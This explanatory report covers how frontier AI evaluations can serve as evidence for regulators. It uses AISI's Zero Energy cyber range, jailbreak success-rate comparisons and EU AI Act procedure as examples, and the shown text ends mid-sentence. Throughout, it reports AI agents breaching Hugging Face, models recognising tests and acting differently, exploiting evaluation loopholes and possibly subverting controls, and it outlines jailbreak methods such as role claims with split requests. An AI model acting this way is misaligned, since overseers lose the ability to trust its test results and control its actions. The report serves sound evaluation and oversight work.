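# Standards of evidence for frontier AI evaluations used in regulation

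## What frontier model evaluations are and who acts on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the term covers systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which can write software, operate computers and work on a task for hours without help. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do or tends to do. Testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to measure its capabilities or look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Other evaluations assess the developer's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

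Developers repeatedly use evaluations to test and fix a model before they decide whether to release it. People well outside the engineering team now rely on the results too. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

A model's evaluation score also depends on the harness and on elicitation. The harness is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory, limits and scoring. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the model to show what it can do, for instance by rewording prompts, training it further on similar tasks or switching off its safeguards. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body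 that tests frontier models and took its present name in 2025. Before then, it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a motivated user might get out of a model. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune the harness on the same tasks that later count, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

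Developers report their tests and safeguards in a system card when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), false statements, deception of users and dangerous capabilities. It also has sections on outside tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how developers reached their results.

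### The main kinds of test

The cheapest type of evaluation is the question benchmark, a standard set of questions that lets testers compare models with one another and over time. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose questions cover knowledge that could interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several others. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For open questions, AISI uses a second language model to mark answers against an expert-written rubric, and calibrates its marking against human scores. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so that benchmark can show almost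 no difference between Astra and a better model.

An agent task gives the model a goal, a computer and some time. In the common "capture the flag" format, the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target system, and the testing software can score success automatically. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger test of hacking skill, in which the firm worked with OpenAI to set the model 226 challenges built on real systems. Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any at the hardest level.

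Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to learn how it can. AISI's experts either work through the steps of a scenario fixed beforehand, such as a particular crime, or start from an open goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model takes them. They usually try each scenario once, so they learn much about how a failure happens but little about how often. To measure how often attacks succeed, developers run sets of them against each new model. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate covers only OpenAI's own set of attacks, not new ones that an attacker might devise. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal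 rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a conversation develops over many turns.

A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. In one that the Frontier Model Forum sketches for biological weapons, novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. AISI compares the model with existing tools such as internet search. Of these tests, uplift studies come closest to what governments fear, which is someone doing with a model's help what they could not do alone. But they are slow and hard to design, their tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the real ones, and AISI considers it impractical to run them in every domain of concern.

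In an audit of practices, outsiders examine how the developer trains, tests and uses its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months on one such audit. They are to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. This includes whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's case for working inside the developer draws on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem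 because it arose much earlier in development.

### Who runs them, and how far they trust the results

Developers still do much of the testing themselves. The UK government's AISI, founded in 2023, often gets access to models before launch. Private evaluators include Apollo Research, Irregular, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the AI lab Transluce, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many have ties to the companies they test.

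Evaluators often work in a hurry. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In its early planning, AISI allowed a few days for a light round of automated tests, one to two weeks for a standard round with some expert red teaming, and several weeks for full red teaming and uplift studies. By those figures, four days is enough for little more than a light round.

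The evaluators acknowledge the limits of their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as they move from a model to a system to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in *Scientific American* the same month, Krywko noted that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

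One difficulty is that a model may react to the test. Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this, which makes the effect harder to spot. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and the newest evidence on it is worse than September's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

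The same people still see value in the tests. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results among the industry's best forms of evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game a task, they are not doing it for some long-term goal beyond the task. His claim covers only current models and one kind of motive, so it is consistent with his warning about other settings.

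Audits also have limits. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Apollo's longer audit was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side has named a specific request that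 OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much access is missing. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

### Who acts on the results

Developers act first, because they decide whether to release a model. Several have published safety frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and treat them as intolerable without adequate safeguards. Developers then have to use evaluations to determine whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes how they can do this in steps. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than an older one that the developer judged safe, the developer may stop there. If not, it looks for a bottleneck, a skill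 that experts think an attacker would need and that the model cannot supply. If it finds none, it simulates the attack from end to end. Developers often mix these steps or run them in parallel.

Governments use evaluation results to advise and to prepare, and regulators increasingly have laws that mention evaluation, though the EU's AI Act, according to NPR, recommends outside evaluators to large developers without requiring them. Courts may be the next to use the results. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge in such a case may have to weigh tests designed for quite different readers. Buyers also act on evaluations. Goryachev notes that GPT-6 Astra is switched off for enterprise customers until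 an administrator turns it on. That administrator may have little evidence besides what OpenAI has published.

### One result, from transcript to decision

A result that AISI published on 1 December 2026 can be traced from test to decision. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). AISI designed it to find out whether a model can get through a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login credentials. It must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account in the company's research domain. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards and the internet connection switched off.

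The raw material of an evaluation is the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did and what came back. In a median run, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The score records only whether the model got the hash. GPT-6.2 Astra got it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra got it in 11 of 11, not counting a twelfth that an infrastructure fault cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got it.

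A "yes" result doesn't record how the model succeeded, so this is the first point at which a claim can go beyond what the test showed. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer hosts. Someone who saw only the scores would count 23 attacks from outside the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise".

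AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that AISI had not planted. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the result should be treated as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, since a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the result. But it is not a floor for success against a real company, because the head start, the absence of a security team and the decision to turn off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation all made the task easier.

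A system card has to go further than reporting a score and judge whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's report, and in the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets this threshold. The card lists its own evaluations for that finding, so it should not be read as a summary of Zero Energy. But comparing the two helps show how much more evidence the threshold requires than a single score provides. Zero Energy bears on the second half of the definition because the models had only a goal and did original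 research to reach it. However, they did not attack end to end, since the router let them skip the first stage, and one small simulation can't establish whether they could exploit many real-world systems.

The verb a developer uses also changes what it is claiming. In August, while testing was still under way, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the first Astra. By the launch in September, it wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold. The August statement requires only that the model perform well enough to leave the question open, while the September statement is a claim that the model has the capability.

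Secondhand accounts can exaggerate claims further. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest run, and the median of about 15 hours appears only further down. The Jakarta Post reports the five-hour time without saying that it was the fastest of twelve runs. Mistakes can also make a result look less impressive. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a "weakly defended" network, but AISI had used that description for an older, easier range.

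The last step is deciding how to act on the result. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the range's security design, responded to AISI's result by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The agency's advice holds up without either claim, since a firm that updates its risk assessment loses little if the range overstated the models' abilities.

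## Deciding whether a test is to find failures or to support a decision

Exploratory testing searches for ways a model fails, and testers may change their approach as they learn. Confirmatory evaluation uses a fixed procedure to test a claim about the model stated in advance, and the result counts for or against that claim. Most red teaming is exploratory, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough usually needs confirmatory evidence.

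Red teaming was designed to expose bad assumptions in a plan, not to measure how often the plan would fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. According to the paper, AI red teaming still has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing results.

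### How the two kinds of test differ

| | Exploratory testing | Confirmatory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find ways in which the model can fail | Test one claim stated in advance |
| Freedom to adapt | Testers change prompts, tools and targets as they learn | Testers follow a fixed procedure and record any departure from it |
| Choice of cases | Whatever looks most likely to fail | A sample that represents the situations in the claim |
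| Stopping rule | Testers stop when they find something, or run out of time or ideas | Testers stop after a number of cases set beforehand |
| What finding the behaviour means | It can happen | It happens at about this rate in situations of this kind |
| What a null result means | This team did not find it with the effort it made | Evidence that the behaviour is rare in these situations, if the test could have detected it |

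Testers find more failures when they can adapt their requests as they go, but adapting also makes their results an unreliable measure of how often the model fails. Suppose a tester rewords a request after each of nine refusals and gets a harmful answer on the tenth try. This doesn't mean the model's failure rate is one in ten, because the ten requests were all different and the tester stopped when one worked. If she had given up after eight, she would have recorded no failures for the same model.

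An automated test can be exploratory too. If a team runs forty benchmarks and reports only the most alarming score, it is exploring, even though each benchmark has fixed questions and marking. With that many scores, one may well look bad by chance. To find out whether the score reflects a real problem, the team has to state what it now suspects and test that suspicion on new questions.

Exploratory testing is enough for some decisions. One verified failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, and it is reason enough to fix a bug. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That possibility was enough to justify adding the safeguards, but would not be enough to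 justify removing them.

The two kinds of test are easiest to confuse when the result is null. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that finding a capability sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failing to find one sets no upper bound. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

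Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation of the current kind can establish an upper bound, which seems right for a model's full potential. But a null result in a confirmatory evaluation can support a narrower claim, for instance that people with certain skills and tools rarely succeed when given a week. That may be enough for a decision about misuse by such people. A null result can't give the same support for a decision about a model acting on its own, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

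### How forensic scientists separate leads from evidence

Forensic scientists face the same choice when the police bring them a stain or a fibre. They may help the police work out what happened, or they may tell a court how strongly a finding supports one account over another. *The Nature of Forensic Science Opinion* (Jackson, Jones and colleagues, 2006) proposed a framework for opinions in both settings, and the distinction now appears throughout the main guidance documents. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, for example, separates investigative advice from evaluative expert opinion.

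The clearest account is in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies to England and Wales. To form an investigative opinion, an expert starts from the findings and looks for explanations, such as how a material came to be where it was. This kind of opinion doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is and may not be balanced, and the Regulator wants experts to make that clear. For an evaluative opinion, the expert starts from two propositions that can't both be true, typically one from the prosecution and one from the defence, and considers how probable the findings would be under each. Experts usually express the answer as a likelihood ratio, which a later section explains.

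The guideline on evaluative reporting by ENFSI (2015), the European network of forensic institutes, does not cover investigative reports. Training slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, describe it as applying only to reports for use in court. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), all the institute's departments had worked with hypotheses and likelihood ratios since 2010, and ENFSI wanted nearly sixty European laboratories to do the same.

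ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) covers both kinds of interpretation. It requires laboratories to document their methods, and to justify and record any departure from them. Laboratories can therefore depart from a fixed procedure when something unexpected happens, as long as readers can see where they did. The distinction between the two kinds of interpretation doesn't depend on whether a trial has begun. OSAC's *evaluative interpretation*, an entry in a US lexicon of forensic terms, repeats ISO's note that experts can also use evaluative reasoning during an investigation.

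AI evaluators could adopt one forensic practice with almost no extra effort. Before examining anything, an expert working under the Regulator's guidance lists the possible observations and assigns each a probability under each proposition. If every observation would be about equally probable under both propositions, the examination probably can't address the question, and the expert should tell the client so. A quiz on published virology could fail this check, because a harmless model and a dangerous one might both score near 100%, in which case the quiz wouldn't help to tell them apart.

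The comparison with forensic science has limits. In a criminal trial, the defence can supply a rival account, and the Regulator warns that without one an expert may be unable to make a meaningful evaluation. In AI testing, nobody has that job by default, so a developer checking its own model has to write down the proposition it would rather not be true, such as that the safeguards fail against a patient attacker, and take it seriously. But AI evaluators also have an advantage over most forensic scientists. A crime leaves a limited number of traces, so the scientist may have to test a theory against the same stain that suggested it. An AI evaluator can run the model again on new cases, and so rarely has a good reason to use the same transcripts both to form a claim and to confirm it.

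### Why a reproduced failure gives no rate

Reproducing a failure rules out some mundane explanations, such as a logging error or a mislabelled model, and shows that the behaviour can happen more than once. But it doesn't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, since the testers chose the prompt because it produced the failure.

If a harmful answer has probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. For a prompt that succeeds half the time, the chance is practically 100%. If two teams each have a few hundred tries, the team attacking the sturdier model is therefore almost as likely to report at least one harmful answer as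 the team attacking the weaker one.

A reader can't correct such a report later unless the testers kept records of their failed attempts. Red teamers who want only an example have little reason to keep them. Chouldechova and her co-authors had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Why attack success rates rarely compare

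Many teams publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge marked as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Readers use these rates to rank models by safety or jailbreaks by effectiveness. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the published evidence often can't support such rankings. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the underlying quantities have to be worth comparing, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

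The main example is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for an older one called GCG, both against the same Llama 2 model. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The study ran this search for 500 steps and then took one answer per request. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For this method, the study sampled 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one to submit to the judge.

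Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the advantage came from the extra tries. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 answers under each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 0.2 for almost all settings, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random. The randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over many tries.

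Repeating a plain request can rival a sophisticated jailbreak. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks gave each method about 50 tries but gave the plain requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries against one of the Llama 2 models, the success rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and most of the others scored less than 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is small enough to cast doubt on how much the jailbreaks added beyond repetition.

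Requests used in a test may not measure what they are labeled as measuring. One of the 160 "harmful" requests in the same study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is safe.

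Judges also make mistakes, and they may make different ones for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge tends to miss harmful answers from the first model and raise false alarms about the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In a similar real case, another team found that its judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

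These experiments used models that are now several years old, so the exact rates matter little, but the problems don't depend on the model. Comparing different red teams adds another problem, because teams differ in skill. A low rate from a team of beginners may reflect their inexperience more than the model's behavior. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and more than half had been doing so for less than a year.

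One organisation can still make a fair comparison between two models, such as OpenAI's comparison of refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, if it gives both the same requests and the same number of tries and checks the judge's errors on each. It also has to consider where the attacks came from. If it kept only attacks that worked on the older model, the newer model will look safer even if it is just vulnerable to different ones.

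### Turning one harmful answer into a confirmatory test

An invented example shows how to turn a red-team finding into evidence that can support a decision. A red teamer tells a model that she is an engineer at a water treatment plant. She breaks her request into small, innocent-looking questions, and in her fourteenth conversation the model explains how to silence the plant's alarms without anyone noticing. An expert confirms that the instructions would work.

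The team first repeats the successful conversation 20 times and gets a harmful answer in six of them, which gives a rough rate for this exact wording. To find out why it worked, the team then changes one thing at a time. The model refuses if the user doesn't mention a job or if she asks for everything at once. It still complies if the plant is changed to an electricity substation. The team now suspects that claiming a job and splitting up the request together get past the safeguards. In forensic terms, this is an investigative opinion. The team formed it to explain these findings, so the same findings can't also confirm it.

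Next, the team writes down a claim and its rival. The claim is that, with the release safeguards on, the model gives usable sabotage instructions in more than 5% of conversations in which the user says they work at a facility and splits up the request. The rival is that it does so in 5% or fewer. Whoever makes the decision should set the threshold, because it depends on how much harm they would tolerate. The team also has to specify the number of tries. If the worry is an attacker who keeps trying, the claim could instead be about at least one success in ten conversations. A 1% chance of success per conversation becomes nearly 10% over ten.

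The team then needs cases it didn't use to form the claim. People who haven't seen the successful conversation write 400 scenarios from a list of facilities, jobs and kinds of sabotage. Experts remove any scenario in which a full answer would do no harm. The team draws 200 of the rest at random, and a second language model with fixed instructions plays the engineer in each. If the team also wants to claim that the trick makes the difference, it must make the same 200 requests without the trick, with the same number of tries.

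The scoring rule is also written before the run. Here, an answer counts as harmful if it contains at least one specific step that would work on real equipment and isn't in a public manual, even if the answer begins with a refusal. Without a rule set in advance, the people marking the answers could settle borderline cases in favor of the result they hoped for.

If an automated judge applies the rule, the team has to compare its verdicts with those of experts on a sample of answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 5% of answers are actually harmful, the judge will flag about 9% of all answers (0.9 × 5% plus 0.05 × 95%), and just over half of those will be false alarms. A model exactly at a 5% threshold would therefore appear to be well over it. Experts can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged answer. They also need to check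 a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed.

Finally, the team runs all 200 conversations once, on one version of the model, without improving the prompts partway through or stopping early. It has already decided how to handle technical faults, such as the one that cut short a GPT-6 Astra run in AISI's Zero Energy test. Later sections cover registering such a plan in advance and choosing the number of cases.

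Suppose experts confirm 31 harmful answers, or 15.5%. This supports the claim, but only for conversations of this kind, so it would be wrong to report that the model gives harmful answers 15.5% of the time in general. If they confirm only two, or 1%, the result supports the rival. The red teamer's original finding would still stand, because the model did give those instructions, and the developer might want to fix the weakness. But the finding would be weak evidence that the safeguards often fail against this trick.

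### Whether fixed tests miss new failures

A fixed test can only find what its designers thought to look for. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations in general have this limit, because attackers may use routes that no evaluator considered, and a model may have learned things from its training data that nobody would think to test. A developer can also train a model on fixed cases until it passes, without making it any safer against other requests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

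The objection holds for fixed tests used alone, so exploration has to continue alongside them. The Forensic Science Regulator describes the same relationship in criminal cases, where investigative opinions may shape the propositions that an expert later evaluates. A confirmatory run can also guide exploration, because anyone who reads its transcripts may notice something that the scoring rule ignores. The scores in Zero Energy, for instance, did not reveal the misconfigured router. Whoever notices such a thing should report it as a new lead and test it on new cases, leaving the original score unchanged.

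Real attackers adapt, so a test with fixed prompts can make safeguards look stronger than they are. An evaluator can address this by fixing the conditions of the attack and leaving the prompts open. For instance, thirty red teamers who have never seen the model could each get eight hours, the same tools and the same goal, with a scoring rule written beforehand. They could adapt freely during that time. The share who succeeded would be close to what a regulator wants to know about attackers with similar skills and resources. This test would cost much more than running 200 scripted conversations, and thirty people would give only a rough estimate.

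Sometimes a team has no time for a confirmatory run. If it has as few days as SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra, it may reasonably spend them all on exploration, because finding a serious failure before release is more useful than precisely estimating the rate of a minor one. Its report should then list the failures it found and describe the effort it made, without giving a failure rate. If the team finds nothing, it can model its wording on the Regulator's guidance on factual reports, under which an expert can state "I found none of the material" as a fact, but not necessarily "None of the material was present".

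## Identifying the decision and the proof it requires

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the decision it supports. One harmful answer in a transcript may justify a regulator's request for the developer's test records, but it is a poor reason to take the model off the market. Before choosing a test, an evaluator needs to know what decision the result will inform and how sure the decision-maker has to be.

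The proof a decision requires depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. If a regulator asks for documents and finds nothing wrong, the developer loses some staff time. If the regulator wrongly orders a withdrawal, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool their business may depend on. Failing to act can also be a mistake, and with a dangerous model it may be the most harmful one. A later section gives the formula for converting these losses into a threshold.

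### The usual standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be of a claim before acting on it. Courts in English-speaking countries use several. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly:

- Reasonable suspicion means that specific facts, and not just a hunch, would lead a sensible person to suspect something. American police need this much to stop someone briefly in the street.
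- A prima facie case is enough evidence to support a finding if the other side has no answer to it.
- The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means that the claim is more likely true than false. Most civil cases turn on it.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable. American courts require it before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.
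- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no doubt that a reasonable person would take seriously. Criminal convictions require it.

Courts mostly avoid putting percentages on standards of proof, except for the balance of probabilities, which means more than 50%. Judges reviewing an agency's decision often apply a different kind of test. Under the American "substantial evidence" standard, for instance, they ask whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding, even if the judges themselves would have reached another.

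A standard of proof applies to the claim a decision relies on, not to the score. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs, which leaves no reasonable doubt that it can get through that range. But those runs may not show, even on the balance of probabilities, that it could get through a real company's network defended by a capable security team.

### Matching the standard to the decision

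No AI law assigns a standard of proof to each action a regulator might take. The standards in the table below are inferred from how other areas of law treat measures of similar severity.

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Plausible standard | What the evaluation has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Staff time | A relevant question, with no suspicion needed if every developer gets the same one | Nothing, or one result that needs explaining |
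| Order more tests | Weeks of work, and outsiders with access to the model | Reasonable suspicion | A reproduced failure, or a serious gap in the developer's own tests |
| Require a safeguard | Engineering work, and refusals of some harmless requests | A prima facie case for a light safeguard, the balance of probabilities for a burdensome one | A confirmatory result for the kind of use that the safeguard covers |
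| Restrict or withdraw the model | Lost revenue, and customers without a service | The balance of probabilities, or a prima facie case if the restriction is urgent and short | Evidence that the danger exists outside the test and that milder measures would not remove it |
| Fine the provider | Punishment of a company that did nothing wrong | Something close to clear and convincing evidence | Evidence that the provider broke a duty, of which a test result is at most one part |

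The water-plant example from the previous section shows that the same findings can be enough for one decision and not for another. The first harmful answer was enough reason to ask the developer how it tests for sabotage. Once the team could reproduce it, a regulator had grounds to order the 200-conversation test. If experts then confirmed 31 harmful answers, the regulator could reasonably require a safeguard against that trick. To withdraw the model, it would need more evidence, such as that the developer could not fix the weakness within weeks, or that people without the model would struggle to find equally good instructions.

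A fine requires a different kind of evidence because the claim is now about the company. The 31 answers show how the model behaves, but not whether the developer knew about the weakness, had looked for it, or was legally required to look for it. The regulator needs dated records of the developer's own tests and decisions to establish this, and a larger test of the model would not help much.

Some decisions are also much harder to undo than others. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model after releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A regulator is therefore justified in delaying such a release on weaker evidence than it would need to interrupt a hosted service.

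### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar range of powers over general-purpose AI models. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. It was using this power in October and reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests did not mean that any of the companies had broken the law.

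The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

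Article 93 sets out what the Commission may do with the result. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Oddly, the same article sets a vaguer condition for the more drastic step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which the Commission need only find "necessary and appropriate".

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). One ground for a fine is failing to give access for an evaluation, which requires no test result.

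*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, including to the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can reach. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a "prima facie finding" that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation sets no other standard of proof for measures against a provider and has no provision on the validity or reproducibility of the Commission's tests.

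A provider that thinks the Commission's test was flawed can object once it receives the preliminary findings. It gets at least 21 days and 50 pages, not counting annexes, to respond, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's unredacted file. Three weeks may be enough to repeat an automated test like Zero Energy, in which the median run took about 15 hours, but would not be enough for a human uplift study. The Commission can extend the deadline.

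Two gaps could make such an objection difficult. The right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the implementing regulation doesn't specify whether those include raw transcripts or scoring code. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging during the evaluation to keep the test confidential, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them. This can leave the Commission with the only record of the evaluation, so the Commission has to keep a complete one.

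### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed official wording on test quality. It is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

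Under the Code, evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three components:

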